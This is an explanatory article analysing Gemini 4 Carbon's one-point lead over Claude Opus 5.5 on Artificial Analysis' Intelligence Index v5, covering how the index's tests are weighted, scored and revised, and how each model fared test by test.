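# Gemini 4 Carbon's one-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5

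## The index and the leading models before late October 2026

On 28 October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Carbon, a new language model from Google, a score of 59 on version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5.5, from the AI company Anthropic, had 58.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported the result on the day Google announced the model. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) noted in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) that Google had last held first place in April, when it shared the position. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* says that developers and corporate buyers follow the ranking closely. The companies it ranks do too. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for example, lists the index first in its own table of Carbon's results.

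### The company behind the index

Artificial Analysis describes itself as an independent benchmarking company. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The company tests AI models and the cloud services and chips that run them. Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, both former consultants, founded the company, which has its headquarters in San Francisco and a second office in Melbourne. Its backers include the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the computer scientist Andrew Ng.

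Artificial Analysis publishes its rankings for free and earns money from related data and advice. The price list in *Access the world's leading insights on AI* includes a Pro subscription at $417 a month per seat and custom-priced plans for larger organizations that add workshops and advice on AI strategy. The company also sells market intelligence and custom benchmarking, and says it works across the AI industry, from hardware suppliers and model makers to businesses that adopt AI. It is unclear from this description whether the laboratories in the ranking are also paying clients.

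Artificial Analysis often has a model before the public does. Google had given Carbon only to selected users when Artificial Analysis published the model's scores, so most outsiders could not have repeated the tests that week, even if they had been willing to pay for them. Google had also limited access to Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, when its scores were published a month earlier. Neither announcement explains the terms of that access.

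### What goes into a score

Artificial Analysis calculates the Intelligence Index by running a model through several tests (nine in version 5) and taking a weighted average of its scores.

Suppose an index gives equal weight to two tests, coding and physics. Model A scores 80 on coding and 40 on physics, which averages to 60. Model B scores 60 and 58, which averages to 59, so A leads by one point. If physics instead has 60% of the weight and coding 40%, A's index score drops to 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56, while B's is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 58 = 58.8. B now leads by 2.8 points, although neither model's test scores have changed. The weights also determine how much a gain on one test raises the index score. On a test with a 10% weight, a model has to gain ten percentage points to gain one index point.

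Each score also depends on an effort level, which sets how much a model reasons before it answers. Companies use names such as low, medium, high and max, but the names do not match across companies. "High" was the top setting on Argon, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models go up to "max". Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in May that it had run an earlier Claude model at max to test its peak performance. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5.5 scores 35 on version 5 at low effort and 58 at max, and that the average price per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. The headline comparison uses the score of 58, from the most expensive setting.

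For tasks that take many steps, a model also needs a harness, the software that lets it use tools and see their results. Artificial Analysis wrote its own, called Stirrup, and made the code public. In AA-Briefcase, a test that simulates office projects lasting several weeks, Stirrup gives the model a folder of source files and a tool for running code on an isolated computer with no internet connection. The model has up to 500 turns to produce and submit the required documents. Every model gets the same harness on a given test, which keeps the comparison fair but does not show how well a model works inside the software its own maker built for it. Artificial Analysis partly covers this in a separate ranking, the Coding Agent Index, which scores models inside coding products.

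Test questions and answers that circulate online can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Developers can also tune a model toward a test they know. A private test set removes most of that risk because its owner withholds the questions or publishes them without the answers.

Some work has no answer key at all. To grade the analysis and presentation in AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis has a judge model look at two submissions for the same task and pick the better one. It then turns the wins and losses into Elo ratings, a method that chess players made familiar. Only the gap between two ratings carries meaning. In the usual form of Elo, if one competitor's rating is higher by *d* points, its chance of winning is

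1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Two sides with equal ratings have even odds of winning. A 100-point lead gives the higher-rated side about a 64% chance, and a 400-point lead about 91%. Artificial Analysis uses a variant of this method that also accounts for each judge's reliability. The judges come from a panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to limit any bias a judge might have toward its own model family. The company also converts pass-or-fail checks on the documents' content into artificial matches, which count toward the rating.

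Artificial Analysis converts Elo ratings to percentages before averaging them into the index. It subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 50%. A lead of 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase is therefore a lead of five percentage points on that test. Because AA-Briefcase has a 15% weight, that lead adds 0.75 points to the index.

### From version 4 to version 4.3

Artificial Analysis has published the index since January 2024 and has changed its contents many times. Version 4, released in January 2026, dropped three tests: MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects; AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition; and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the most capable models had come so close to perfect marks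 on the old tests that their scores no longer separated them.

Their replacements were much harder. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and penalizes made-up answers, GDPval-AA uses practical tasks from 44 professions, and CritPt uses research-level physics problems. The best model on CritPt at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 11.6%, and several models solved none of the problems.

Version 4.1 followed on 16 June. Artificial Analysis (2026) presented it as a shift toward agentic work, in which a model plans and acts over many steps with tools. The agentic category's weight rose from 25% to 34%. The company replaced two agentic tests with harder successors and removed IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, because it too had saturated. It also began publishing cost per task, the average price in dollars of running a model on one index task.

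Two more versions came out within days of each other in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 on 4 September, writing that it had held back changes to keep the index stable during a run of major launches, but that models were now improving too fast to wait for version 5. It added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, in which a model must answer questions from long professional documents and gets credit only if it meets every criterion. It removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because it too had become saturated. It also doubled the weight of private material from version 4.1, to 40% of the index, and said this was meant to make the index harder for laboratories to game.

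The changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* dates version 4.3 to 7 September. In that version, Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of working through a computer's command line, with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. It also replaced a test of banking customer service with AutomationBench-AA, whose 657 private tasks span business software such as email, spreadsheets and sales records. A model that breaks a rule in one of these tasks scores zero on it, however much of the task it completed. The private share rose to 45%.

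These are sensible reasons for changing a test, but every change also moved the scale. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported that the best score was 73 on version 3 and 50 on version 4. No model had got worse, and the models whose scores appear below also stayed the same while the index changed.

| Model | v3 | v4.0 | v4.1 | v4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
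| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | – | 57 | 46 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 61 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 59 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | 59 | 41 |

Scores on one version of the index cannot be converted to another by subtracting a fixed amount, because different models' scores change by different amounts. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), but on version 4 it was one point behind. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 59 on version 4.1 but were six points apart on version 4.3. Carbon's score can also mislead when read by itself. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's cheaper model, scored 59 at the start of September and Carbon scored 59 at the end of October, but the two are far apart in ability.

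### Close results at the top

The lead was also one point when version 4 of the index launched in January 2026, with GPT-5.2 at 50, Claude Opus 4.5 at 49 and Gemini 3 Pro at 48. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then scored 57, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By April GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had also reached 57, which left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tied for first place. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 23 April that GPT-5.5 had taken the lead by three points.

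The July result is the closest parallel to Carbon's. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on version 4.1, and Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, scored 60. Artificial Analysis (2026) called the two "effectively tied". The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported the same score and described Opus 5 as the most capable model. Three months later, when Carbon also led by one point, Artificial Analysis used the headline "new #1". "Effectively tied" and "new #1" are both consistent with a one-point lead, but they would give readers rather different impressions of it.

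Another tie opened version 4.3 in September, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both on 53.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September as the first of its Claude 5.5 family. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic claimed that the model matched Fable 5.1 on most work and cost 40% less to run than Opus 5. The list price was $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output (tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write). Franzen (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that this was a fifth below the price of Opus 5. The model had a clear lead on the index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives it 58 on version 4.3.2 and first place among the 212 models in its class. Running the whole index on it cost $8,708.

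The next challenger, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was a smaller model, also from Anthropic. On 28 September, Artificial Analysis posted that it had scored 56, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reproduced the post. The model used more output tokens per task than any other Artificial Analysis had tested.

Two days later, Google returned to the leading group with Gemini 4 Argon, its first closed model above the cheaper Flash line in more than seven months. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a score of 53, level with GPT-6 Astra, one point above OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had shared first place in April. Artificial Analysis attributed the gains to fewer made-up answers and better agentic work. Argon had the same list price as Opus 5.5, with a 50% discount at launch. Google released it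 first to selected users and then to paying subscribers in mid-October, about two weeks before Carbon appeared.

At the end of September, Anthropic held the top two places, and Opus 5.5 was five points ahead of the best model from any other company. Version 5 replaced the old index on 27 October. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both, but GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57 and Argon fell from 53 to 50. Opus 5.5's lead over the best model from another company had therefore shrunk from five points to one before Carbon had a score.

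## How version 5 of the index is built and why Opus 5.5 led it first

Artificial Analysis published version 5 of the index on 27 October 2026, a day before it scored Carbon, and called it the biggest upgrade since version 4 in January. The company added FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, each with a weight of 15%. To make room, it removed GDPval-AA (10%), the scientific programming test SciCode (10%) and AA-LCR (5%), a test of reasoning across long documents. It also cut the weight of GDP.pdf from 10% to 5%. Three other tests kept their weights but got new or revised questions. Tests whose content is unchanged from version 4.3 make up only 35% of the index.

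Because these changes shifted the scale again, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index the same day to track models over time on one continuous scale.

The nine tests fall into four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the total.

| Evaluation | Category | Tasks | Runs per task | What earns credit | Test set | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Knowledge work | 91 | 1 | Elo rating from content checks and head-to-head comparisons | Private | 15% |
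| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 657 | 1 | Share of objectives completed; zero for breaking a rule | Private | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 100 | 5 | Meeting every criterion | Public | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 132 | 3 | Weighted share of criteria; zero for failing a blocking check | Private | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 66 | 3 | Passing every check | Public | 10% |
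| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Science | 70 | 3 | Passing every check | Public | 15% |
| CritPt v2 hard subset | Science | 40 | 5 | Correct final answer | Private | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | General | 3,000 | 1 | Accuracy (10%) and not hallucinating (5%) | Private | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | General | 1,000 | 1 | Correct final answer | Public | 10% |

When Artificial Analysis runs a task several times, it averages the results, so a model that passes a Terminal-Bench task in two of three runs gets two thirds of the credit.

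### Knowledge work

AA-Briefcase has four simulated projects, with two to five tasks for each week. The source files include Slack messages, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and board papers. Every task is a separate run, and for later weeks Artificial Analysis may give every model the same standard versions of the earlier documents, so poor work in the first week doesn't affect the later ones. This makes the scores easier to compare, but it also removes one of the harder parts of a long project, having to build on your own earlier work.

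Artificial Analysis converts Elo ratings to percentages with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2,000, counting ratings below 500 as 0 and ratings above 2,500 as 100%. GPT-5.5 at medium effort anchors the scale at 1,000, which converts to 25%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating on 27 October, 1,812, which converts to 65.6%, or 9.8 of the 15 index points available. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so models added later do not change that model's score. The company chose the range from 500 to 2,500, and Elo ratings have no natural maximum. Dividing by 1,500 instead would make every gap on this test a third wider.

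AutomationBench-AA uses tasks from Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. The model works in simulated versions of applications such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira, and has up to 50 turns to find and use the right functions. Code, rather than a judge model, then checks the final state of the applications. A model that completes six of a task's eight objectives scores 75%, provided it broke no rules.

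GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, is stricter still because an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion for its task. The 100 tasks draw on 4,592 pages, and a judge model checks the answers against 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, with independent misses, would meet all 13 about 34% of the time (0.92^13). The best model on 27 October scored 33%, so a low score is compatible with answers that are mostly right.

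### Coding

The tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 come with long and exact instructions. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reproduces part of one, in which the model has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. Hidden checks compare the replacement's output with the original's, including on odd cases such as empty networks, and then time it. To earn any credit, the replacement must be correct and run at least 5,000 times faster than the original on average.

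Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, calls Terminal-Bench 4.0 a great benchmark for isolating pure intelligence, but objects that working programmers rarely get instructions like the benchmark's. They get a short, informal request, without being told to reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions or write tests that would catch a bug. FrontierCode is based on that situation and tests whether a maintainer, the person responsible for an open-source project, would accept the model's change.

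There was already evidence that code can pass tests without satisfying a maintainer. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a review by four maintainers of 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes to a project's code, that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark with automated grading. Many of the pull requests that passed the grading would not have been merged.

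FrontierCode's scoring centers on blocking criteria. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* defines a blocking criterion as something a maintainer would treat as a hard stop in a review. An attempt scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion or if a scanner detects that the model looked up the solution. Any other attempt gets the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Some criteria test thoroughness. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighboring part, the model should fix both.

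More than 20 maintainers built the tasks from their own projects, and Cognition puts the work at over 40 hours per task. The maintainers also helped write the scoring criteria, but automated tests and a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, apply them. The score therefore predicts what a maintainer would decide, and its accuracy depends on the criteria and the judge. 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, instead reported for the Chinese technology site DoNews that the maintainers score the models' changes themselves.

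FrontierCode 2.0 is much harder than its predecessor. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code, and it has 43% more blocking criteria. Weaker models' scores fell the most. In Cognition's own runs, Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% on FrontierCode 1.1 to 45.5% on 2.0, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, dropped from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between them grew from about 10 points to about 28.

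Artificial Analysis ran the tasks itself in Stirrup and got 46% for Opus 5.5 and 42% for GPT-6 Astra, close to Cognition's 45.5% and 42.8%. The agreement is reassuring because the choice of harness can change scores considerably. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Science

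Researchers at Stanford University lead Terminal-Bench-Science, and scientists from many institutions contributed tasks from their own research. The benchmark has 19 tasks in the life sciences, 17 each in the physical and mathematical sciences, nine in engineering and eight in the earth sciences. The model works in a terminal for up to 1,000 steps, twice the limit in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and must again pass every check.

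In the first published results for Terminal-Bench-Science, the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 30% of the tasks. On 27 October GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Opus 5.5 scored 59%. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, because Claude Opus 5 was run in Anthropic's own coding product, Claude Code, whereas Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same simple harness, mini-swe-agent. But scores roughly doubled, which is a larger change than the harness effects Epoch AI measured, so most of the gain probably comes from better models.

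CritPt v2 corrects and clarifies 70 research-level physics problems from the original CritPt. The model can now run Python code, without internet access, and has 50 turns to submit a number, formula or function for CritPt's server to check. The index uses 40 of the problems. Artificial Analysis left out the other 30 because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts.

Leaving out the easy problems lowers every score and widens every gap. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the 40 hard problems and Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both also solved the 30 easier ones every time, their scores on the full set would be

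(30 + 0.72 × 40) / 70 = 84% and (30 + 0.61 × 40) / 70 = 78%.

An 11-point gap on the hard subset is thus about six points on the whole set. Using the hard subset helps the index separate the best models, but a reader who sees "72%" may underestimate how much of CritPt these models can now solve.

### General knowledge and reasoning

AA-Omniscience v1.1 has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, half as many as before. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, and corrected ambiguous or wrong ones. Accuracy on the test counts for 10% of the index, and another 5% comes from a score that favors declining to answer over giving a wrong answer.

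HLE-Diamond is based on *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced 2,500 questions by subject experts, each with a definite answer that a quick internet search would not turn up. It was meant to be the last academic exam of its kind that AI models would need. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI have since cut and revised it to 1,000 questions, of which half mainly test reasoning and half mainly test knowledge. Models answer without tools, and a judge model compares each answer with the official one. Images accompany 272 of the questions. Models that cannot read images must answer these from the text alone, and Artificial Analysis counts their wrong answers.

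### The case for private test sets

Version 5 is the first version of the index to consist mostly of tests with private test sets or withheld answers. Their share rose from 45% to 60%, entirely because of FrontierCode. Artificial Analysis gave no separate reasons for removing GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR, but all three used public questions, so dropping them made room for FrontierCode without reducing the private share elsewhere.

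Public questions can end up in a model's training data without anyone at a laboratory intending it, so deliberate gaming, the company's stated worry in September, is only part of the problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes this happening to a benchmark whose tasks came from public code. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, partly because the tests required details that the instructions did not mention and that a model could know only if it had seen the solution.

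FrontierCode 2.0 was also new. Cognition released it only hours before Artificial Analysis published version 5, so labs had little time to tune their models for it.

But outsiders cannot look for mistakes in private questions, and mistakes are common. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-LCR, a public test with 100 questions, it corrected 16 answer keys. A private test with as many errors could produce wrong scores for a long time unless its owner noticed them. The company publishes sample sets for AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which show what the questions are like but do not let anyone check the real ones. Private questions are also not completely secret, because Artificial Analysis has to send them to the maker's servers to test a model that runs only there, although it can keep the answers to itself.

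GDP.pdf, HLE-Diamond and both Terminal-Bench tests, which make up the remaining 40% of the index, are still public. A laboratory could still tune a model for these tests, and a gain of ten percentage points on each would add four points to its index score.

### The standings on 27 October

Behind Opus 5.5 (58) and GPT-6 Astra (57) came GPT-6.1 Sol with 55, all at max effort. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places between them. Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46, the best score for an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. (Moonshot AI had announced it as such but had not yet released the files.)

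No model led everywhere. Six different models each came first on at least one test.

| Evaluation | Leader on 27 October | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 (net score) | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 15% |
| CritPt v2 hard subset | GPT-6 Astra | 72% | 10% |
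| AA-Briefcase | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,812 Elo | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67% | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Gemini 4 Argon | 78% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 33% | 5% |

The tests that Opus 5.5 led have a combined weight of 40%, and those that GPT-6 Astra led have 25%. But the margins matter more than the number of first places, and they were small. Opus 5.5 was four percentage points ahead of Astra on FrontierCode, worth 0.6 index points, and four ahead on HLE-Diamond, worth 0.4. Astra was four ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science, worth 0.6, and 11 ahead on CritPt, worth 1.1. Astra's CritPt result came from high effort, while its 57 on the index came from max. If Astra did about as well on CritPt at max, Opus 5.5 was about 0.7 index points behind on these four tests, which make up half the index, and must have been about 1.7 ahead on the other five.

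Opus 5.5 led one of those five, AA-Omniscience, and its HLE-Diamond results also suggest that knowledge is a strength. Opus 5.5 and Astra both got 78% of that test's reasoning questions right, so the whole difference between them came from the knowledge questions, where Opus 5.5 got 58% and Astra 50%. Opus 5.5's first-place finish therefore seems to rest at least partly on knowing more facts, and less on reasoning better.

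The new tests also help explain why Astra caught up. Version 5 gave a weight of 15% to a science test on which Astra happened to score highest. Argon, by contrast, scored 25.7% on FrontierCode, according to 杨, about 20 points below Opus 5.5. That test accounts for three of the eight index points between the two models. Argon's first place on AutomationBench-AA made much less difference because that test has a weight of only 5%.

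### How much the effort level matters

Opus 5.5 ranked first only at max effort. At low effort, which costs about a tenth as much, it scored 35 points, one behind Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, at max effort. A company using Opus 5.5 at low effort therefore gets quite different performance than its top ranking reflects.

Artificial Analysis found that effort matters more in version 5 than before. The score difference between low and max effort grew from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The new tests probably explain much of this, because they involve hundreds of steps and often give no credit for nearly correct work, so a model that stops early or skips a check loses many points.

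Running the models also became more expensive. With Opus 5.5 at max, a task on version 5 cost Artificial Analysis $10.04 on average, about two thirds more than the $5.98 it cost on version 4.3.2. Among the ten highest-scoring models, costs on version 5 ranged from $0.96 per task for GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24 and GPT-6.1 Sol $1.27. Opus 5.5 therefore cost 61% more than Astra, which it led by one point, and about eight times as much as Sol, which it led by three.

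### Lambert on the difficulty of building benchmarks

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, responded to version 5 the next day in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026). He argues that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard". Hill-climbing means improving a model step by step against a score. This is expensive, but laboratories know how to do it. There is no comparably clear method for making a benchmark that measures something meaningful at the limit of what models can do, and Lambert thinks people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is.

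Good questions are expensive, which is part of the problem. AI Engineer, which runs a conference for people who build with AI, published an account of a 2026 talk that put the price of a hard benchmark task at about $15,000, based on expert work at $250 an hour. Tasks also become too easy as models improve. Replacing a third of them each year would cost another $5 million annually, which implies a benchmark of about 1,000 tasks. At the same hourly rate, the 40 hours that Cognition reports for each of FrontierCode's 132 tasks would cost $1.3 million in total.

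Budgets like these tempt people to take shortcuts, and the speaker, Heiner, named a problem with each. Public data brings contamination, help from AI makes the test circular, cheap labor lacks expertise, and small samples are noisy. Version 5 does well on expertise because maintainers, physicists and other scientists wrote or reviewed many of its tasks. It does less well on sample size, since CritPt, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science together have 176 tasks but make up 35% of the score.

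Lambert also objects to how people read the result. In *Lecture 12*, Lambert recalls that two leading models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, came out in the same week in February 2026 with tiny differences on the main benchmarks. These differences "settled nothing about which model to use", and people learned what separated the models by working with them. In an April essay about open-weight models, Lambert (2026) writes that the Intelligence Index had become the most popular measure of how far open models were behind closed ones, but that a single number hides which capabilities the open models have and which they lack.

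The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader under version 4.3 and 12 points behind under version 5, although the change of tests had not made any model worse. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model under version 5, had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, 31 points less than Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 29 points less than GPT-6 Astra.

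杨 links the wider gap to the move to private questions and the greater weight of agentic work. Harder questions are a more likely cause than private ones. The scores give little support to the idea that open models had looked better than they were by training on public tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed furthest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public. It was closer to the leaders on the private tests, though still 20 points behind in coding and 27 in physics.

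## Carbon's results on 28 October, test by test

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon a day after version 5 of the index came out. In *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, presented it as the company's strongest model and singled out cybersecurity and "long horizon" work, meaning tasks that take many hours or days.

Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Google at first gave access to Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders in its Fairwind Program. Google promised a broad release "as soon as possible", once it had gathered feedback and improved the model's guardrails. Varun Mohan, who heads Google's coding product Antigravity, said defenders came first because of Carbon's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities. Attackers could also use such a model to find flaws, so there is a case for giving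 defenders a head start.

Argon had taken the same route. When Carbon took first place, Argon, which scored nine points lower, was still the model that most of Google's customers could try. Google did not publish a technical report on Carbon or disclose its size, so outsiders had little information to explain why it scored higher.

### How Google used the ranking

Google's results table compares five models on 17 benchmarks, with the Intelligence Index in the first row. The rows for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, two components of the index, also use Artificial Analysis' figures. Carbon has the best score in all three rows.

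Carbon's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Google's table depends on which models Google included. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2% and Carbon second with 65.2%, but Google's table covers only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The table also leaves out AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode 2.0, CritPt and GDP.pdf, the other four index tests on which Carbon trailed. However, Google also left out HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, which Carbon led, so the omissions don't look like simply an attempt to hide bad results.

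Carbon has the highest score in 14 rows of the table on Google DeepMind's site, though Franzen counted 15. Opus 5.5 leads on OSWorld-2.1, a test of computer use (87.2% to Carbon's 81.5%), and GPT-6 Astra leads on the coding test FrontierSWE 2 (65.5% to Carbon's 61.2%). The third exception is RiemannBench, a test listed under science and mathematics, on which Google's own Argon scored 76.0% and Carbon and Astra both scored 72.0%.

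The second row is the Vals Index, another composite ranking. Carbon leads Opus 5.5 there too, by 70.4% to 70.2%. Carbon's predecessor, Argon, has 69.2%, so Carbon was barely better than Argon by this measure, while the Intelligence Index puts them nine points apart. The two indexes use different scales, but they also rank models differently. Argon is ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Vals Index and well behind it on the Intelligence Index.

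Carbon's clearest lead in the table is in cybersecurity. It scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, against 42.4% for Astra and 34.5% for Opus 5.5. This ability had little effect on Carbon's ranking because the Intelligence Index has no separate security test, although Terminal-Bench 4.0 includes some security tasks. Google emphasized Carbon's cybersecurity ability more than any other and withheld the model from the public because of it.

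Google kept using the index after the launch. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced a later Google chart that lists the Gemini 4 models' Intelligence Index scores in a row labeled "Quality".

### Scores on the nine evaluations

The table below uses Artificial Analysis' results, with Carbon and Argon at high effort and Opus 5.5 at max. A dash marks a score that Artificial Analysis did not state in the text of its articles. Where it gave only a ranking, the table shows the limit that the ranking implies. For example, Carbon led HLE-Diamond, so it scored at least as high as Opus 5.5.

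| Evaluation | Weight | Carbon | Opus 5.5 | Argon | First place on 28 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% or more | 68% | – | Carbon |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 64.8% | 59.0% | 52.9% | Carbon |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (net score) | 15% | 54 | 48 | 46 | Carbon |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 77.8% | – | 78% | Carbon |
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 15% | 1,609 | 1,796 | 1,483 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1,812) |
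| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% or less | 46% | 25.7% | Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 65.2% | 59.6% | 57.1% | Kimi K3.1 Pro (67.2%) |
| CritPt v2 hard subset | 10% | 72% or less | 61% | – | GPT-6 Astra (72%) |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 28.4% | – | – | Muse Wonder Full (33%) |

Two of these figures were published after the launch. Carbon's GDP.pdf score appeared three weeks later, in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Opus 5.5's AA-Briefcase rating comes from a later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, where ratings had moved by a few points since October.

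### The four first places

Carbon led four tests, which together make up 45% of the index. It took first place from Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, from GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, and from Argon on AutomationBench-AA. Opus 5.5 had led tests worth 40% of the index on 27 October, but a day later it led only FrontierCode 2.0, which is worth 15%.

Carbon came first on Terminal-Bench-Science with 64.8%, ahead of Astra's 63.3%. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 70 tasks three times, for a total of 210 runs. The scores correspond to 136 successful runs for Carbon, 133 for Astra and 124 for Opus 5.5. Carbon beat Astra by only three runs, but it beat Opus 5.5 by 12, which added about 0.9 points to its index score relative to Opus 5.5's.

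Carbon's lead on AA-Omniscience was wider. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives it a net score of 54, compared with 48 for Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Carbon gave fewer right answers than Opus 5.5 but came out ahead because it gave far fewer wrong ones. The index counts accuracy and hallucination separately instead of using the net score. This gives Carbon a lead of about 1.2 index points over Opus 5.5, the largest on any test for which both models' scores are known.

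Two Google models, Carbon and Argon, nearly tied on AutomationBench-AA. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* lists Carbon at 77.8%, and Argon's score on 27 October was 78% after rounding. Artificial Analysis reported that Carbon was ahead. If so, its lead was at most 0.3 percentage points, which is less than 0.02 index points at the test's 5% weight.

According to the same page, Carbon completed 94% of all objectives, the highest share of any model, but it scored only 77.8% because a task earns nothing if the model breaks a rule. The gap suggests that Carbon lost all credit on roughly one task in six. A business that wanted to automate its sales records might care more about that failure rate than about the 94%.

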